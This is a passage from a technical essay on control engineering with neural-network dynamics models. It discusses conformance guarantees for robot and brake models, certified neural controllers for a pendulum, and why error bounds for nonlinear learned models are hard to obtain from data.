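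### Where ConfID's guarantee ends

ConfID's bound on the linearisation error can be too loose on the robot data. The robot is a KUKA KR300 R2500 with six joints, and the nominal model combines rigid-body mechanics with a friction term that contains tanh(20v), where v is a joint's velocity. This term changes sign sharply around zero velocity. ConfID bounds the linearisation error by half the largest second derivative times the square of the deviation. The second derivative of tanh(20v) reaches 308, so a velocity deviation of 0.2 rad/s gives a bound of about 6, although tanh can't change by more than 2. The loose bound enlarges the sets for the next step, which enlarges the next bound, and after a few steps the calculation can diverge.

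Torque uncertainty makes this worse because it acts through the inverse of the robot's mass matrix, which depends on the joint angles. For reachset and trace conformance, the paper therefore leaves it out and represents the errors as state disturbances and sensor noise. Even so, the calculation diverged for both in one repetition. For simulation conformance, the model includes torque uncertainty because each linearisation spans a single step, but the calculation diverged when the same model predicted several steps ahead. Leaving torque uncertainty out of two of the three models is a real gap, because a motor that delivers slightly more or less torque than commanded is an obvious source of error in a robot. A network with steep tanh units could cause the same problem, but ConfID doesn't test this because its three test systems all use physical equations for the nominal model.

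The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which restricts it more than any of this. The pendulum in the ConfID tests hangs down and is 5% longer than the model assumes, the same error that toppled the upright pendulum. The recorded swings start within 0.3 rad, where the wrong length changes the acceleration by at most 0.14 rad/s². ConfID has to absorb this error into the torque and other uncertainties. If the pendulum later swings out to 1 rad, the error is 0.39 rad/s², and the recorded data contain no sign of it. The coverage formula remains correct, but only for swings like those in the record.

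The coverage figures also apply only to runs of about half a second, the length of each run in the comparisons. As with the parked cart, an uncertainty that explains short runs may be the wrong one for long runs. The paper notes that the guarantees don't hold when operating conditions change.

### A black-box brake component

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which shares two authors with the ConfID paper, uses a neural network as the nominal model for a car brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit receives a reference pressure and builds up pressure in the caliper, and friction between pad and disk turns this pressure into braking torque. The study treats the hydraulic unit as a black box supplied by another company and trains a network with 16 tanh neurons to predict the next pressure from the last ten reference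 pressures and the last ten measured ones.

The uncertainties sit inside the network:

p⁺ = W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁ + w) + b₂ + w′.

The vector z contains the 20 past pressures, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the trained weights and biases. The vector w shifts the bias of each neuron, w′ shifts the predicted pressure, and another term accounts for pressure sensor error. These three terms have 18 bounds in total to identify.

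Shifting a neuron's bias produces an error whose size depends on the state, which a constant noise bound can't represent. For example, the identification procedure set the bias-shift bounds on 15 neurons to zero and allowed the remaining neuron's bias to shift by up to 1.74. The only other non-zero bound was on the sensor's error. If the remaining neuron's input is 0, the shift changes its output by up to 0.94, nearly the whole distance to its limit. If the input is 4, the neuron is saturated, and the same shift changes its output by only about 0.02. The model is therefore uncertain mainly in conditions where this neuron is not saturated.

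The data came from eight braking tests with different temperatures and surface conditions, including a wet and a corroded disk. The reachable sets contained all the measured pressures, as the identification requires. This is weak evidence for the model, for several reasons:

- With 18 bounds and eight tests, the formula for expected coverage gives 1 − 18/9 = −1, which guarantees nothing. A guarantee of 95% would take 359 tests. The study itself says that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests.
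- All eight tests used the same reference pressure, so even many more tests of this kind would say nothing about other braking commands.
- The same eight tests served to train the network and to identify its uncertainties. A network usually fits its training data better than new data, so the bounds may be too small. The study's general recipe avoids this by taking a model from physics or from a separate data set.
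- The linear program printed in the study has no allowance for the linearisation error. A linear approximation of tanh at zero overstates the effect of a shift of 1.74 almost twofold, so it isn't certain that the network itself can reach every measurement.

The study also models the whole brake with physical equations and six uncertain terms, identified from six of the tests. The model's sets also contained the measurements from the other two tests. A deterministic model fitted to all six tests had a mean squared pressure error at least seven times that of any model fitted to a single test, so the operating conditions matter, and the sets covered their effect. After a software update doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the sets missed part of a new run. The study enlarged the bounds to cover that run without changing the model's equations. This is useful in product development, but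 if the bounds are widened after every miss, no run can refute them, as with the motor's perturbation.

### Joining separately identified models

The study's main theoretical result is that if each part of a system has a reachset-conformant model, connecting these models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole system. In the feedback case, the input at each step can depend only on earlier outputs.

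The proof follows the order in which signals pass through the system. The first model's reachable sets contain every output that the first real part can produce. The second model takes these sets as input, so its own reachable sets contain every output that the second real part can produce. For a feedback loop, the same argument applies one time step at a time.

The study connects the network for the hydraulic unit to a separate friction model, which has three uncertain terms and predicts torque from pressure. The combination predicts braking torque from the reference pressure without further identification. Its sets were wider than those of the friction model with measured pressures and those of the physical model of the whole brake. The theorem's proof shows one reason such combinations lose precision. The friction model must allow for every pressure sequence whose values lie in the successive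 reachable sets, including sequences that jump back and forth in ways no real run does, like the parked cart's move from 1 to −1.

The theorem assumes that each model conforms for every admissible starting state and input, which data can't establish, so the study also proves a probabilistic version for models identified from data. A run of the whole system can fall outside the combined sets only if at least one part falls outside its own, so the probability of a miss for the whole system is at most the sum of the probabilities for the parts. With n runs for each part, the expected coverage is at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + …)/(n + 1), the same guarantee as identifying the whole system at once. Different teams can therefore identify components in parallel before anyone has built the complete system.

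The probabilistic version requires the runs used to identify a part to be statistically interchangeable with the runs the part will go through inside the complete system. This is hard to achieve in a feedback loop because a new controller produces new inputs, so records made without that controller usually don't meet the requirement. Records from a gentle controller have the same problem.

### Verifying a controller against a perturbation

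An uncertainty model is useful only if someone can prove that a controller works for every system in it. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do this for a neural network controller and a perturbation Δ of the kind used in robust control. The system is an upright pendulum with a motor of limited strength. If the controller commands a torque u, the pendulum receives u + w, where w is the unknown output of Δ and

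|w| ≤ 0.25|u|

at every moment. This sector bound covers, among other things, a motor that is up to 25% weaker or stronger than the model assumes.

To prove stability, Junnarkar and colleagues use a function V of the state as a Lyapunov function. They look for the largest region V ≤ ρ in which, for every permitted perturbation w, the next state stays in the region and V doesn't increase. They check this with the network verifier α,β-CROWN, which bounds the network's output over a whole box of inputs and splits the box if the bounds are too loose. They write the perturbation as w = 0.25 w̃u, where w̃ is an extra input between −1 and 1, so the verifier covers every permitted perturbation in the same way as every state.

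Training uses a gradient search to find states and perturbations that violate the conditions, then adjusts the controller and V to remove the violations. The search can miss some violations, so the final proof relies only on α,β-CROWN.

For comparison, Junnarkar and colleagues derive linear matrix inequality (LMI) conditions, the usual tool of robust control. These conditions treat the sine in the gravity term and the limit on the motor's torque as unknowns too, each confined between two straight lines. The table gives the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular velocity. The last column comes from a separate experiment without Δ, in which a bounded disturbance acts on the motor and the proof bounds how strongly it can affect the state.

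| Method | Area with Δ (rad·rad/s) | Computing time with Δ | Area with a disturbance instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMIs | 0.80 | 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 6.0 | 21 minutes | 8.2 |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V only | 7.1 | 106 minutes | 10.8 |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V and the controller | 8.1 | 115 minutes | 12.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the verifier. The first two rows use the same controller and the same V, so the 7.6-fold increase with Δ measures the precision the LMIs lose by treating known functions as unknown. Training added another 35%. Some of the remaining limit is physical, because the motor's maximum torque of 0.75 N·m barely exceeds the 0.74 N·m that gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. A motor that is 25% weaker can't hold the pendulum at rest beyond about 50 degrees from upright, so no controller could achieve a region that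 includes those resting states and holds for all permitted perturbations.

The proof applies to a discrete-time version of the system with 0.01 s steps, and it excludes a small neighbourhood of the upright position. The pendulum's equations are textbook physics with exact parameters, and the bound of 0.25 is assumed rather than measured. A learned network could replace the equations, since α,β-CROWN was built to bound networks, and extra inputs like w̃ could represent the network's bounded error. The engineer would still have to obtain that error bound, and each extra input enlarges the space the verifier has to search.

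The sector bound also excludes some errors that matter in real machines. Because it applies at every moment, w must be zero whenever the command is zero. A motor with a neglected lag violates this because it keeps pushing for a short time after the command returns to zero. The set therefore excludes the two lags that limited the gain in the robust-control example, whatever number replaces 0.25. Junnarkar and colleagues plan to extend the method to integral quadratic constraints, which limit a weighted combination of signals over time rather than at each moment and can describe perturbations with memory.

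## Where does the comparison with neural networks break down?

An engineer with a learned model has to get the error bound from data, and the classical methods for this suit linear systems with few parameters. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* treats system identification and adaptive control as predecessors of machine learning in control, and attributes the new difficulties to the scale, flexibility and opacity of modern models. But some of them come from the machine being controlled and would remain with any other kind of model.

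### From one response to all the others

When a linear, time-invariant system starts at rest, its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each input, and delaying an input only delays the response. Suppose the cart from the set-membership example starts at rest, without noise, and a single push of 1 gives it a speed of 0.5 and then 0.4. A push of 2 followed by a push of 1 must then give it a speed of 1.0 and then 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, even if that sequence was never tested.

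Willems' fundamental lemma generalises this. One sufficiently exciting trajectory of a linear system is enough to describe every trajectory the system can produce (*Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets*, 2020). For the cart, 21 samples with suitably varied pushes determine every possible run of ten steps. The lemma is exact only when there is no noise (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control*, 2020).

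Nonlinear machines generally have no such rule. Write e for the difference between the machine's true dynamics and the network's. If e is 0.01 at one state, it can be anything at another unless something limits how fast e changes. If its slope never exceeds S, then

error at a new state ≤ S × (distance to the nearest training state) + (largest training error).

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* derives this bound and illustrates it with a one-dimensional example. In the example, the training error is at most 0.116, every point of the region is within 0.363 of the data, and S is 0.192, so the network is within 0.186 of the truth throughout the region.

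As with Milanese and Novara's residual method, the bound is tight only if the slope limit applies to the error itself. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) instead adds the machine's slope limit to the network's. Suppose the machine and the network each have slopes of up to 10, but the slope of the error e is at most 0.2. At a distance of 0.1 from the data, the sum of the two limits allows the error to grow by 2, while the limit on e allows 0.02.

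Time invariance helps less with neural networks than in the linear case. If the error is e = 0.1x², it acts like a gain of 0.1 when x is 1 and 0.3 when x is 3. The error function is fixed, but a linear analysis has to treat it as a time-varying perturbation, and the engineer needs to know how large x can get in order to bound the gain.

Some nonlinear systems become linear when extra variables are added. For example, if x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + x₁², then x₁, x₂ and x₁² together follow a linear rule. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2024) extends the lemma to such systems. An engineer who uses the extension has to know that the machine is one of them.

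### A slope limit that no finite record can supply

As Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, an engineer who has sampled only some points can't derive the slope limit S from them, because the steepest slope is a maximum over all points. The data yield only a lower bound on it, with a chosen confidence. Similarly, a rule studied in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) takes the smallest slope limit consistent with the data. This estimate approaches the true limit as data accumulate, but the engineer never knows how far it still is from that limit.

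*Planning with Learned Dynamics* estimates S statistically. The method draws many batches of random pairs of states, records the steepest slope of e in each batch, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these values. It then adds a margin to that upper end so that the estimate exceeds the true S with probability ρ. The planner needs three such constants, so its overall guarantee holds with probability ρ³, or 86% if ρ is 95%.

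The theory behind the fit is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. If e has a steep ramp that fills one millionth of the region, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 random samples all miss it. The batches then contain only gentle slopes, and the fit may well pass the method's goodness-of-fit test. The method also requires a machine without noise, because two different readings at the same state would imply an infinite slope.

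Model invalidation has the same weak point. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) extends invalidation to systems known only to have a bounded slope, and it estimates the bound from noisy data. Its theorem shows that 691 samples are enough to be 99.9% sure that fewer than 1% of random data points violate the estimated bound, but it does not limit the size of those violations. If the estimated bound is too small, the test can reject a correct model.

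### 1.4 quintillion copies of one network

Set-membership identification often describes what the data allow as a region of parameter values. For a network, this region is hardly usable.

In a network with a single hidden layer of 16 tanh units, swapping two units along with their weights and biases leaves the output unchanged. So does reversing the sign of one unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With 16! ways to order the units and 2¹⁶ ways to choose the signs, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ weight settings give exactly the same function. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if the network has no redundant units, these settings are all different and no others give the same function. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) reports the same two symmetries in tanh networks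 of any depth. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that ReLU networks have infinitely many equivalent settings, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

The simple shapes that engineers put around a feasible set work badly for neural networks, because different weights can give the same function. For example, a single unit a·tanh(wx) gives the same function at a = w = 1 and a = w = −1, but their midpoint, a = w = 0, gives zero for every input. In general, reversing the signs of every hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights in a tanh network gives an equivalent network. The midpoint between the two networks ignores its input because its input weights are all zero. Any box, ellipsoid or polytope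 that contains the whole feasible set also contains this midpoint.

An engineer can remove the copies by allowing only positive output weights and listing the units in a fixed order. But very different weights can still give nearly the same function. For example,

1,000 tanh(x + 0.000001) − 1,000 tanh(x)

is never more than 0.001 from zero. If the true function is zero and the noise bound is 0.001, readings of zero can't rule out these two units. Nor can they rule out output weights of a million with a shift a thousand times smaller, so the feasible set extends to infinity however much data the engineer collects. Bioli and colleagues prove that weights can't run off to infinity while the network converges to one that has the same number of units, none of them redundant. Engineers rarely know how many units a machine's dynamics require, though, and a generous choice leaves spare ones.

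None of this affects the network's predictions, which are the same for equivalent weights. Bounds on the function itself, such as Milanese and Novara's cones, don't involve the weights, and neither do bounds on its error e. The brake-system network used one trained set of weights, with bounded terms added around it.

One useful exception is a network whose hidden layers are fixed by the engineer, leaving only the last layer unknown. The model is then linear in its parameters, and the feasible set is again a polytope. Musavi and colleagues give the example of a network with GELU, a smooth activation function that their theory covers. With the hidden layers fixed, the noise bound also has to cover whatever part of the dynamics those layers can't reproduce.

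### Zero error on the training data

A model with two parameters can't fit 1,000 samples exactly unless the system has that form, so its leftover error is evidence about the model. A network with enough units can exactly fit any finite set of measurements with distinct inputs, so its training error can be zero whether or not the model is good.

Suppose a network passes exactly through the three measurements from the set-membership example, (0, 0), (1, 0.6) and (2, 0.9), and predicts 0.75 at 1.5. With a slope limit of 1, the true value lies between 0.3 and 1.2, as we saw, so the prediction could be off by as much as 0.45.

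The training data also give a misleading estimate of the slope of e. At all three points e is zero, so its estimated slope is zero and the error bound is zero everywhere. Suppose that a fourth, exact measurement at 1.5 gives 0.95. The error rises from 0 to 0.2 over a distance of 0.5, so the slope limit must be at least 0.4. Only data not used in training can show this, so *Planning with Learned Dynamics* estimates S from a separate set of independent samples.

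Held-out data usually measure the average error, but a safety proof needs the largest one. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* notes that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits how far the measured mean squared error can be from the true one. If no squared error exceeds 1, then with 1,000 test samples the true average is at most 0.048 above the measured one, with 99% confidence. But a mean squared error of 0.01 could come from a network that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere or from one that is perfect in 99% of cases and wrong by 1 in the rest, and the controller might depend on the second network in those remaining cases.

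### From two dimensions to twelve

The error bound grows with the distance to the nearest data, so the data have to fill the region. Suppose each axis is divided into 10 cells, with one measurement in every cell of the resulting grid. A pendulum's state has two dimensions, angle and angular velocity, so it requires 100 measurements. The state of a six-joint robot arm has 12 dimensions, six angles and six velocities, so it requires 10¹². Collecting them at 1,000 measurements a second would take about 32 years. Including the six motor torques would add six more dimensions.

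Even then, coverage is worse in twelve dimensions than in two. If every axis has length 1 and each measurement is at the centre of its cell, the farthest a point can be from its nearest measurement is 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.17 in twelve.

The slope limit also gets harder to estimate. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that this is true whatever the function. For one estimation method, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a worst-case probability of failure of at most

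3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where n is the number of samples, d the dimension, δ the required accuracy and κ a constant that depends on d. With δ at 0.1, the power of δ falls from 10⁻³ in two dimensions to 10⁻²³ in twelve. Leaving aside the change in κ, the theorem then needs 10²⁰ times as many samples.

In a linear model of the same arm, each of the 12 next-state values depends on 12 state values and 6 torques, so the model has 216 unknown coefficients. Each noise-free sample gives 12 equations, so 18 well-chosen samples determine all the coefficients.

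This contrast makes linear systems look easier to identify than they sometimes are. Dahleh and colleagues proved that, under worst-case noise, the required length of an experiment can grow exponentially with the length of the system's response. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* shows that even under random noise, some classes of linear systems need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of states, whatever the algorithm. The typical case is a chain in which noise or inputs excite only one end and each state weakly drives the next. If every link passes on a tenth of the signal, the twelfth state receives 10⁻¹¹ of it. When noise excites every state directly, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

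A nonlinear system can be hard to identify even without millions of unknown weights. Musavi and colleagues extend their two-parameter example to d states, with one parameter that has an effect only when the state is more than d away from zero. The inputs and the noise are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Starting from rest, the chance that the next state is far enough from zero for that parameter to have an effect is 37% for d = 2, but about 1 in 7 billion for d = 12.

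An engineer can avoid filling the whole space with data in two ways. The first is to stay near the data already collected. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* builds a trusted region from balls around training points and plans paths only inside it. The paper tests this method on a simulated six-dimensional quadrotor and a seven-joint arm. The planner needs at least as many inputs as states, and the arm meets this requirement because the engineer commands its joint velocities directly. The planner can't be used on an arm with six motor torques as inputs and 12 states, although the error bound still applies.

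The other way is to build in knowledge of the machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* illustrates this with a car on hilly ground whose true height is 0.01 cos(18p) at position p, with a gap in the measurements. A model built from matching periodic functions predicts the ground accurately across the gap, while a Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical model, needs much wider uncertainty bands there. With the wrong functions or settings, either model can give wrong predictions with narrow uncertainty bands. The textbook equations of a rigid robot arm likewise reduce the unknowns to masses, lengths and friction coefficients, as long as those equations hold.

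### Small errors that add up

Verifying a safety property means following a model over many steps, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose the machine obeys y⁺ = 0.99y + u and the model is y⁺ = 1.01y + u. As long as y is between −1 and 1, the one-step prediction is off by at most 0.02. Starting from y = 1 with no input, the machine's output after 500 steps is 0.007, while the model's is 145.

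Milanese and Novara examined this problem in 2005 for the method described earlier. They point out that fitting a model to minimise its one-step error doesn't ensure a small, or even bounded, simulation error. With a linear model, the engineer can check afterwards whether the fitted model is stable. This check is harder with a nonlinear model, so they derived a condition that guarantees a bounded simulation error.

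Their model is a linear part plus a set-membership correction whose slope is at most γ. The linear part must be stable, which means that any deviation in it shrinks at least as fast as cρᵗ after t steps, for some constant c and some ρ below 1. The condition is

γ < (1 − ρ)/c.

Two runs of the whole model with the same inputs then converge, because their difference shrinks like λᵗ, with λ = ρ + cγ < 1. At each step, the true system departs from the model by at most r, which is half the largest distance between the upper and lower limits on the function. Old errors die out while new ones arrive, so the simulation error stays below

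cλᵗ × (initial error) + Kr

for some constant K, provided that the machine stays in the region where the assumptions hold.

For the simulated mass, spring and damper, c is 19.8 and ρ is 0.952, so γ has to be below about 0.0024. Milanese and Novara set it to 0.0024, following their advice to choose an unfalsified value that also meets the condition. The true slope of the residual is more than 30 times as large. The simulation error is still bounded, because whether the model's runs converge depends only on the correction the engineer built. But r no longer limits the one-step error, so the size of the bound is wrong. Even a correct bound would be of little use, because Milanese and Novara do not specify K, and the usual estimate, c/(1 − λ), is in the tens of thousands here.

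A neural ODE has no linear part to supply the stability. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) derives an inequality for the distance between the true trajectory and the modelled one. It contains only the model's error along the true trajectory and the network's own slope limit, L. If the error never exceeds ε, solving the inequality gives a distance after time t of at most

(ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

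With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the bound is 0.03 after one second and 110 after five. It is valid but may be far too pessimistic, because a slope limit doesn't distinguish growth from decay. The model x′ = −2x also has L = 2, but an error of 0.01 in x′ never moves its prediction more than 0.005 from the true state.

A tighter bound therefore requires proof that the network's trajectories converge. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* lists conditions for proving this, including contraction conditions for neural ODEs. For recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, there are conditions for δ-ISS (incremental input-to-state stability). Under δ-ISS, the effect of different starting states dies out, and any remaining difference between two runs depends on the difference between their inputs. These conditions serve the same purpose as Milanese and Novara's limit on γ. A model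 of an upright pendulum without a controller can't meet them because the real pendulum's trajectories diverge, so the engineer has to analyse the model and controller together.

### What a network makes easier

The error e is the difference between the machine's dynamics and the network, and the engineer knows the network completely. A computer can evaluate the network at any state, calculate its slope there, and bound its output over a whole region, which nobody can do with the machine.

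We can bound a neural network's slope from its weights alone. If no activation function is steeper than 1, which holds for tanh and ReLU, the slope is at most the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices. Spectral normalisation can keep this product small by rescaling each matrix during training.

The product of the layers' largest singular values can greatly overestimate how much a network amplifies a signal. Suppose the first layer multiplies one signal by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the first signal by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each matrix has a largest singular value of 10, so the product is 100, although the two layers together amplify neither signal. Tighter methods exist, but the one that *Planning with Learned Dynamics* considered didn't scale to its networks.

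A network also need not be much steeper than the machine it models. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that, for any function with a limited slope, some network approximates it as closely as we like and is hardly steeper. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that network, and the paper's stability guarantee still requires a slope limit for the unknown dynamics.

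A simulator producing a million samples a second could put a measurement in each of the arm's 10¹² cells in about 12 days. The engineer could then bound the difference between the network and the simulator quite tightly, but the difference between the simulator and the machine would remain, as it did for the network trained on simulated swings of the 1.00 m pendulum.
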